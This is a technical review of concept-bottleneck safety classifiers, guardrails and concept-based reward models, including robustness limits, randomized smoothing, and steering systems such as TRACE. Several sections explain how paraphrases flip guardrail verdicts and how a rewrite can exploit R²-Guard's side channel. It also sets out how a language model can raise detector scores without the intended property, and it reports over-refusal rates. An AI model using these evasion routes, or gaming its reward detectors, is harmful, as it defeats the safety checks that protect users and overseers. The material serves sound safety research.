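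The limit doesn't make the detectors stable. If an attacker can move each of 50 concept probabilities by 0.02, the changes add up to 1, and the limit then rules out nothing. A small change can also move a text across the cut-off.

The proof assumes that the detectors' uncertainties are independent, and Chen and Zhao's analysis of accuracy also assumes that the attributes are complete. A model with incomplete attributes can be stable but still wrong. The running example, for instance, lets through a revealed home address in almost any wording.

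### Tolerating a few wrong attributes

Chen and Zhao then change how the model combines attributes so that it can tolerate some wrong ones. Suppose a no-entry sign is normally red and round with a slash, and an attacker makes the colour detector report blue. The original model gives weight to "blue, round, slash", which isn't linked to the no-entry class. The modified model counts that combination towards the no-entry class because it differs from the usual one in only one attribute.

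How many errors this can absorb depends on how different the classes are. If the usual combinations of any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the model groups each class with unusual combinations up to

r = (d − 1)/2, rounded down,

attributes away. It adds up the probability of each group, multiplies it by what the circuit predicts for that class's usual combinations, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

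In the main test, each image showed five handwritten digits and the model had to give their sum. The attacker targeted one digit at a time and could change each pixel by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the targeted digit fell to almost zero. The original model then gave the right sum for less than 40% of the images, while the modified model did so for more than 80%. Without an attack, both were right more than 99% of the time.

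These images suit the method unusually well. Chen and Zhao used only ten of the 100,000 possible combinations of five digits, and no two of the ten share a digit in the same position. One correctly read digit therefore identifies the other four. With d = 5, the model can tolerate two errors.

Real classes are often closer together. In the original traffic-sign data, d is 1, so r is 0 and the modification offers no tolerance. Chen and Zhao merged signs into four broad groups to raise d to 3. Even then, attacking one attribute also disrupted the detection of others, because the detectors had learned shortcuts such as using a diamond shape to recognise white. Training on attacked images reduced this problem.

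The running example has the same difficulty as the original traffic signs. A bomb recipe and a history of the crossbow differ only in I, so the distance d is 1. Chen and Zhao suggest repeating attributes to increase the distance, but copies of one detector would fail together. Three separately built detectors for "gives usable instructions" could provide real redundancy if the same rewording rarely misled more than one of them.

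Chen and Zhao also varied r in the digit task. At r = 5, every group contained every combination, so the image no longer affected the answer. Accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. A model can be completely unaffected by attacks and still be useless, so tests of robustness have to report accuracy as well.

Their mathematical comparison of the two versions is less convincing than the experiments. It assumes that no alteration can change any attribute value's probability by more than a factor of e^ε, so with K attributes, each combination's probability changes by at most a factor of e^(Kε). They derive a limit of e^(Kε) − 1 for the modified model. For the original, they multiply this limit by half the number of combinations. But each combination's probability changes by at most e^(Kε) − 1 times its own value, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the total change is at most e^(Kε) −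 1. Their distance measure halves the total change, so the original's limit is (e^(Kε) − 1)/2, which is smaller than the modified model's.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier more stable without changing its parts. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the input slightly, the collection of random copies changes only slightly, so an answer with a large majority keeps its majority.

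For continuous inputs, the noise usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer cannot change within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.128. In practice, a developer estimates the probabilities from perhaps 1,000 copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

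One method for yes-or-no concepts makes many noisy copies of the concept values by flipping them at random, takes the majority verdict, and guarantees that verdict against a certain number of deliberate flips. Suppose the noise flips each concept 10% of the time. To guarantee that one deliberate flip can't reverse a safe-or-unsafe verdict, more than 94.4% of the copies must agree. In the worst case, the 5.6% that disagree are all copies in which the noise flipped the concept the attacker chooses, so they make up about 56% of the copies with that flip. After the attack, 90% of the copies have that concept's flipped value instead of 10%, so about half of all copies get the other verdict and the original verdict can lose its majority.

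When all three concepts are present in the running example, adding this noise to the hard scores leaves 98.1% of the copies classified "unsafe", which guarantees that the label stays "unsafe" if one score is wrong. When only W and I are present, 82.9% of the copies are classified "unsafe", and there is no guarantee. The eight-row table already shows both results, but smoothing also works when a head is too large to list in a table.

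### Image bottlenecks under attack

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same network. They used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into concepts and then into a picture. Altering the random numbers changes the picture gradually, which they call a geometric change, and altering the concepts changes its content, which they call a semantic change.

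The table shows how often each classifier kept its original answer when software searched for damaging changes to generated pictures of birds.

| What the attacker altered | Strength | Ordinary | Ordinary, smoothed | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| Random numbers | 0.03 | 8.0% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 71.0% |
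| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 55.5% |

The bottleneck was more stable than the ordinary classifier when the attacker altered the random numbers, and less stable when the attacker altered the concepts. Smoothing helped in every row. It also had a cost, since smoothing over concepts reduced the bottleneck's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 100% to 82.5%. (The starting figure is 100% because the researchers kept only pictures on which both classifiers agreed, and counted the shared answer as correct.)

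The evidence for greater vulnerability to concept changes comes mostly from the weaker attack. At a strength of 0.03, the gap is three percentage points, or about six pictures if the test used the study's usual 200. Not every changed prediction is a failure, because changing a concept can also change the right answer. If the generator redraws a bird with different wings, a different species may be correct.

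The bottleneck's advantage also disappeared when the changes were random. At the smallest random geometric change, the bottleneck changed its answer on 31.4% of the birds and the ordinary classifier on 27.1%. Most of these gaps were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Smoothing also generally guaranteed a smaller distance for the bottleneck, for example 0.092 against the ordinary classifier's 0.103 at σ = 0.1. For concept flips, the average guarantee on birds was less than 0.01 of a flip for both classifiers.

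Zhang and colleagues use these differences to explain an earlier disagreement. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), Sinha and colleagues found that bottlenecks were vulnerable to attacks that added concepts to the model's scores or removed them. Training on attacked images reduced the damage. Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottlenecks kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. But they measured the final class, while Sinha and colleagues attacked the concept scores. Both findings can be true, because an attack can change several concept scores that have little influence on the final class.

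This explanation is plausible, although the new study did not repeat the earlier experiments. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that bottlenecks help most when the classes resemble one another. In a task that added ten similar classes to the original ten, a moderate random geometric change altered 6.1% of the bottleneck's answers and 8.0% of the ordinary classifier's. With a different underlying network, the bottleneck's answers changed more often than the ordinary classifier's (10.0% compared with 6.7%). A developer can't count on a bottleneck for robustness without testing the actual system.

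### Rewording a text

Chen and Zhao's limit also applies to text, if the attacker chooses from a set of permitted rewrites instead of making small changes to pixels. Finding the largest change that any rewrite can cause is the hard part. Pixels vary continuously, so researchers can search all the images within a distance too small for a person to notice. The size of an edit to text is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Distances between embeddings don't solve this, since a threat and a denial of one can have similar embeddings.

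Smoothing has the same limitation. A developer could randomly delete or replace words to obtain a guarantee against changes to a few words, but a paraphrase may change nearly every word in the input.

Without a suitable measure of distance between texts, researchers test samples of rewrites. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased language-model responses and gave them to six ordinary guardrails. Depending on the guardrail, at least one paraphrase reversed the label for 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently called unsafe, compared with less than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. Judging by the percentages, some of the "unsafe" groups were probably very small.

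The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some paraphrases may differ enough from the original to justify a different label. In one published pair, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only the second implies that the request was unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guardrail to give all the paraphrases of a response similar scores. This reduced the average rate of reversals by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guardrails. Training them towards the average score often produced fewer reversals but lowered accuracy, because it pushed the guardrails towards calling everything safe. Results were mixed on styles absent from training. In the larger Llama Guard, reversals fell among confidently unsafe responses but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% among confidently safe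 ones.

A developer could train each concept detector in the same way, as long as the rewrites preserve that concept. If a rewrite replaces profanity with polite wording but keeps a threat, the score for "threatens a person" should stay the same, while the score for "uses profanity" should fall.

Learned features may need such training too. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap in active features by roughly 30%. This matters for systems such as LLMSymGuard, whose blocking rules use such features. The drop in overlap doesn't show how often a verdict would change, since a rule might not use the features that switched on or off.

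The closest test of a concept-based safety classifier comes from *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024). The system estimates the probability of harm categories such as "self-harm", then combines these probabilities using weighted logical rules. One rule might be that self-harm instructions imply self-harm, so a high score for the first can compensate for a low score for the second. Kang and Li report that the system outperformed Llama Guard by 59.5% against attempts to get round safeguards.

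That result doesn't show that a bottleneck helps, because R²-Guard also uses a direct estimate of whether the text is unsafe. This estimate is a side channel that an attacker can exploit without changing any category score. Suppose the self-harm score is 0.6, the direct estimate is 0.4, and the only rule is that self-harm implies "unsafe", with an invented weight of 2. The system multiplies the probability of every combination of the two labels that obeys the rule by e², then rescales, which gives a final probability of 0.58 that the text is unsafe. If a rewrite lowers the direct estimate to 0.1 and leaves the self-harm score at 0.6, the final probability falls to 0.19.

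Researchers could test this directly by building an ordinary classifier and a strict bottleneck on the same language model and training both on the same texts. They would then give both the same rewritten texts, after people had checked that the rewrites keep the original meaning. Counting changes in both the concept scores and the verdicts would show whether the two earlier findings on images both hold for text.

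## Using concept scores to filter, train or steer a language model

Most of the tests described so far measure a classifier on a fixed set of texts. A developer also wants to know about the language model that produced those texts, such as how often it gives users harmful answers once the classifier is in place. A bottleneck makes it easy to check whether the filter blocked a response because it scored 1 for usable instructions. But how often the language model helps people build weapons depends on what users ask, what the model writes, and what the developer does with the classifier's output.

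### Filtering responses

Suppose a language model writes a million responses, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the filter, about 1 in 9,900 responses that reach users is harmful, down from 1 in 1,000. But 100 harmful responses still pass, and only about 8% of the blocked responses are harmful.

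These results depend on the language model and its users as much as on the filter. If 1% of the responses were harmful, the same filter would let 1,000 harmful responses through, and about 48% of the responses it blocked would be harmful.

Readable reasons help reviewers sort the blocked responses. Reading all 10,890 would take about 180 hours at a minute each. If 3,000 of them are guides to sharpening kitchen knives, all blocked for W and I, a reviewer who reads 20 from that group can spot the pattern and suggest a new concept. Until the developer changes the filter, it still misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. After a change, the developer must measure both rates again.

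The reasons help much less with the 100 harmful responses that pass, because nothing in their scores led to a block. A reviewer reading passed responses at random would find one harmful response in about 9,900.

### Rewards built from named concepts

Filtering doesn't change what the language model writes. To change that, developers often train it with a reward model, which gives each response a number. People usually compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the reward r so that

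P(people prefer response a to response b) = logistic(r(a) − r(b)).

A response with a reward of 3 should therefore beat one with a reward of 2 about 73% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes many responses, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. An ordinary reward model outputs only the final number, so nobody can see whether a high reward reflects helpfulness or length. A concept-based reward model first scores the response on named properties, then combines those scores.

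OpenAI's rule-based rewards from 2024 are an early example. Mu and colleagues add a weighted sum of features, based on propositions such as "the response refuses", to the output of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ weight × feature.

The total is not a bottleneck, even though its second term is, because the helpfulness model reads the whole response. Over-refusal rose slightly when the researchers dropped that model for safety-related prompts, so this side channel was probably useful.

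To fit the weights, they generated responses of known quality to each prompt. A prompt that deserved a refusal might get one ideal refusal, two clumsy or judgemental ones, and one response with the forbidden content. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, because there are only about 20 weights.

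The researchers then judged responses from the trained language models without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human preference data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, but human preference data produced the safest responses. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a firm refusal, so the safety differences are based on few responses.

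ArmoRM, also from 2024, uses broader concepts. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings, called objectives, which include honesty, verbosity and code readability. A small network reads the prompt and decides how much each objective should count, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. The reward is

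R = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity),

where rᵢ is the score for objective i, and the weights gᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Two responses to the same prompt with equal objective scores therefore get equal rewards, but the same scores can earn a different reward on another prompt.

The researchers added the verbosity penalty because most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. They chose each λᵢ to make that correlation zero on a reference dataset. This doesn't guarantee zero correlation on other texts, including those a language model writes after training against the reward.

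ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. An ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and one with over 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. On the safety part, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the same-size model scored 87.8. However, only one of ArmoRM's 19 objectives directly concerns safety. It predicts whether a response is safe but explains little about why a response is unsafe, as would a vocabulary whose only concept is "harmful".

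### A concept bottleneck reward model

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) explicitly presents its reward model as a concept bottleneck, with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the weight on each concept depends on the prompt.

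The study is mainly about saving money on labels. A concept label records which of two responses is better in one respect, such as honesty, so labelling every pair for every concept is expensive. The researchers use active learning, in which the model's current uncertainty determines which labels to buy next. Their best rule estimates the expected information gain of each label:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction).

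Here H is uncertainty, and the averages run over several plausible versions of the model. If one version gives a 90% chance that the first response is more honest and another gives 10%, the average prediction is 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each version alone has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero, because the versions do not disagree about anything a label could settle. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative. This is presumably a slip.)

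In five runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 256,000 language-model responses, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the concepts with the most variable scores helped little. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response was about the same for every rule.

The experiment provides little evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4o supplied the concept labels and the researchers calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of them. This guaranteed that the ten concepts contained everything needed to determine the preference labels. Oddly, better concept scores still did not lead to better preference predictions. One possible explanation is leakage, in which the model predicts preferences from scores that don't measure the concepts they are named after.

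The advantage of active learning disappeared when the researchers switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3 embeddings. They suspect that Llama 3's training data included UltraFeedback. They did not train a language model against the reward, so the study doesn't show what such training would do.

### What ArmoRM rewards

A reward model's objectives are named from the start, but the names still need testing. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) introduced software for examining the inside of reward models and applied it to ArmoRM and to Skywork, an ordinary reward model of similar size. One test finds a direction for a property, such as formality, by contrasting the activations for responses that differ in it. The test then takes the cosine between this direction and the direction in which the reward increases.

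In ArmoRM, the cosines between the overall reward direction and the directions for agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging were all between −0.052 and 0.080, so none of the six is close to the reward direction. In Skywork, the cosines were between 0.245 and 0.340.

The cosines don't show that ArmoRM's objectives are misnamed. Nadaf's software treats the average of the 19 objective directions as ArmoRM's reward direction by default, and the test appears to use that average. If the 19 directions were of equal length and at right angles to one another, a helpfulness direction that matched one of them perfectly would have a cosine of only 1/√19, or about 0.23, with the average. The average also ignores the prompt-dependent weights and the verbosity penalty. Only two of the six tested properties, helpfulness and verbosity, share a name with an objective.

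Nadaf also added each direction to the activations and measured the change in reward. Adding the helpfulness direction raised ArmoRM's reward by 0.0079 and Skywork's by 0.847, but ArmoRM's rewards are on a much smaller scale. The average gap between the better and worse response in the helpfulness pairs was 0.08 for ArmoRM and 6.4 for Skywork. The increases were about 10% and 13% of those gaps, so ArmoRM may respond to helpfulness nearly as strongly as Skywork does.

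A direct way to test whether the names are accurate would be to compare the helpfulness direction with ArmoRM's own helpfulness objectives, which the software can extract separately. Paired edits of the responses would also test this, as they do for a safety classifier's concepts.

### Raising a score without the property

A detector that works well on ordinary text can fail once a language model trains against it. Suppose the detector for "gives usable instructions" mostly responds to numbered lists, and the reward for a response is 1 minus the detector's score. The table tracks 1,000 hypothetical responses to dangerous requests.

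| Response | Score for I | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a numbered list | 0.95 | 400 | 20 |
| Instructions in ordinary paragraphs | 0.10 | 50 | 330 |
| Refusal | 0.02 | 550 | 650 |

Training raises the share of responses without usable instructions only from 55% to 65%, a much smaller improvement than the rise in average reward from 0.60 to 0.94 suggests. The detector is unchanged, but its accuracy on the model's responses falls from 95% to 67%.

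This can happen even if the language model has no intention to deceive. Training makes high-reward responses more common, and a paragraph of instructions receives almost as much reward as a refusal. If the two had exactly equal concept scores, training on a reward based only on those scores would not favour the refusal. The language model can also get worse in ways the concept list doesn't cover without losing any reward.

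To measure this effect, researchers have to evaluate the trained language model with something other than the scores used to train it. Mu and colleagues did so with 790 unsafe prompts from real users. The table shows the share of responses that each of three automatic judges rated safe.

| Safety training | Same propositions as the reward | OpenAI moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
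| None | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Human preference data | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

If the language model had learned to exploit the propositions, the judge that uses them should rate it much safer than the other judges do. All three judges agree to within a point, which is good evidence against large-scale exploitation. But the model saw each safety prompt only once during reinforcement learning, so longer training could give a different result. The judges may also share blind spots.

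When a smaller, weaker language model graded the propositions in the same study, the trained model refused more safe prompts but stayed about as safe, so a developer who tracked only safety would have missed the problem. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mainly encourage refusal. Their first attempt with human preference data also produced a model that refused too much. It had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The tuning data for that reward model contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the reward model gave refusals almost the same reward as helpful answers.

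Other experiments are less informative because their training and test scores come from the same model. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small language model on mixtures of ArmoRM's objectives, then evaluated it on five of them. Three of the five weren't used in training, which makes the test harder. But ArmoRM produced all five scores, so a rise in its honesty score can't establish that the responses became more honest.

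Nadaf proposes a stronger experiment but has not run it. It would involve leaving one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, training a language model against that reward model, and checking whether the missing quality deteriorates as predicted.

Developers can compare a grader's scores with human scores before training, as *SAVeR²* (2026) did for a safety reward with several weighted terms. Written scoring guidelines brought its language-model grader's scores closer to the human ones. Developers should repeat the comparison on responses from several points during training, because the responses change as the language model learns. If the concept scores keep improving while human labels level off, the language model has probably started to exploit the detectors.

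### Steering with TRACE

Steering changes a language model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. Sun and colleagues' chatbot, for example, has a toxicity setting that anyone with access can change by hand. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system that detects harmful responses as a model writes them and edits the activations responsible for the next word.

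TRACE learns concepts that have no names. It builds a codebook of 800 vectors from a language model's activations and assigns each token to the nearest vector, which it treats as the token's concept. Training favours vectors that help predict the activations four layers later, so the codebook keeps information the language model uses later. An extra penalty pushes harmful and safe responses towards different concepts.

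The system then estimates how harmful each concept is from labels on whole responses. If a concept appears in N training responses, H of them harmful, and the overall share of harmful responses is r, then

p = (H + 10r)/(N + 10).

The harmfulness score is (p − r)/(1 − r) if p is at least r, and (p − r)/r otherwise. It runs from −1 to 1, and TRACE counts a concept as harmful if its score is above zero. Suppose 30% of all responses are harmful, and a concept appears in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful. Then r is 0.3, p is 0.66 and the score is 0.51.

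This score is an association with response labels, as Garg and colleagues themselves say. A concept that represents numbered steps would count as harmful if harmful responses contained more numbered steps than safe ones, even though recipes have them too. The penalty that separates harmful from safe responses probably strengthens such associations. When the researchers steered the language model Qwen on 1,441 prompts whose original responses were safe, TRACE found at least one "harmful" token to edit in 1,081 of the new responses.

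To detect harm, a small network reads the response token by token and estimates a hazard q for each token, the chance that the response becomes harmful there. The running risk is

risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

The cumulative score can never fall, and small hazards add up. A hundred tokens with a hazard of 0.7% each push it past the threshold of 0.5. The network is trained only on labels for whole responses, so the token at which the score crosses the threshold may not be where the harmful content begins.

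The network receives the activations as well as the concepts, so it is not a bottleneck. An experiment on Qwen shows what each input contributes, measured by F1 during generation on two datasets:

| Input | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Concepts only | 0.795 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.837 | 0.935 |

The concept-only version, a true bottleneck, loses about five points on WildGuard and two on S-Eval. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the full detector's accuracy comes mostly from the activations.

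The full detector had a higher F1 than Kelp, an earlier system that monitors activations, in five of six combinations of language model and dataset. For Qwen on WildGuard, it caught 251 of 284 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 65 of 1,441 safe ones. About 79% of its alarms were correct, partly because 16% of the test responses were harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Its false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline requests.

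TRACE steers the model whenever a new token falls under a harmful concept, even if the risk hasn't crossed a threshold. For each harmful concept, it finds the benign concept with the most similar average activation and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It rotates the token's activation towards that direction without changing the activation's length. Concepts with higher harmfulness scores get larger rotations.

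The table shows how often the language models gave harmful responses to prompts that had originally produced them, and how often they refused prompts that had originally received safe responses.

| Language model and dataset | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Refusals, unsteered | Refusals, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard | 87.3% | 30.6% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 63.4% | 6.2% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
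| Llama, WildGuard | 85.4% | 59.2% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama, S-Eval | 76.6% | 11.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| InternLM, WildGuard | 84.1% | 43.5% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| InternLM, S-Eval | 79.5% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.4% |

Harmful responses became much rarer, and refusals hardly changed. A simpler method, which adds a single "refusal" direction to the activations, eliminated harmful responses but made the models refuse more than 92% of the prompts that had previously received safe responses.

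Some of TRACE's improvement may come from damaged text, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. A response that repeats itself until it makes no sense is no longer harmful, and it doesn't count as a refusal because the refusal measure only detects phrases such as "I cannot". Three of the six settings in the table failed to meet one of the researchers' own limits on text quality. With Llama on WildGuard, steered responses averaged 0.39 on a scale where 1 means that no three-word sequence repeats. When the researchers gave every harmful concept in Qwen the maximum rotation, harmful responses on WildGuard's validation prompts fell from 41% to 17%, but safe responses that failed a quality check rose from 10 to 30 out of 200.

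The experiment is good evidence that the edits change what the language models write, but weaker evidence that the harmfulness scores identify the right activations to edit. Rotating the activations of the same number of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount would help separate the effect of the scores from the effect of disturbing the text.

TRACE also records which concepts it detected and edited, and a language model names them afterwards from examples. For Qwen on WildGuard, three independent naming attempts produced an agreed name for 422 of the 796 concepts common enough to test. In the harmful responses that TRACE correctly detected, concepts without an agreed name made up 76% of the record on average. Both the original concept and its replacement had agreed names in only 7.9% of the 462,924 edits, so a reviewer would rarely find a description of what a given edit changed.
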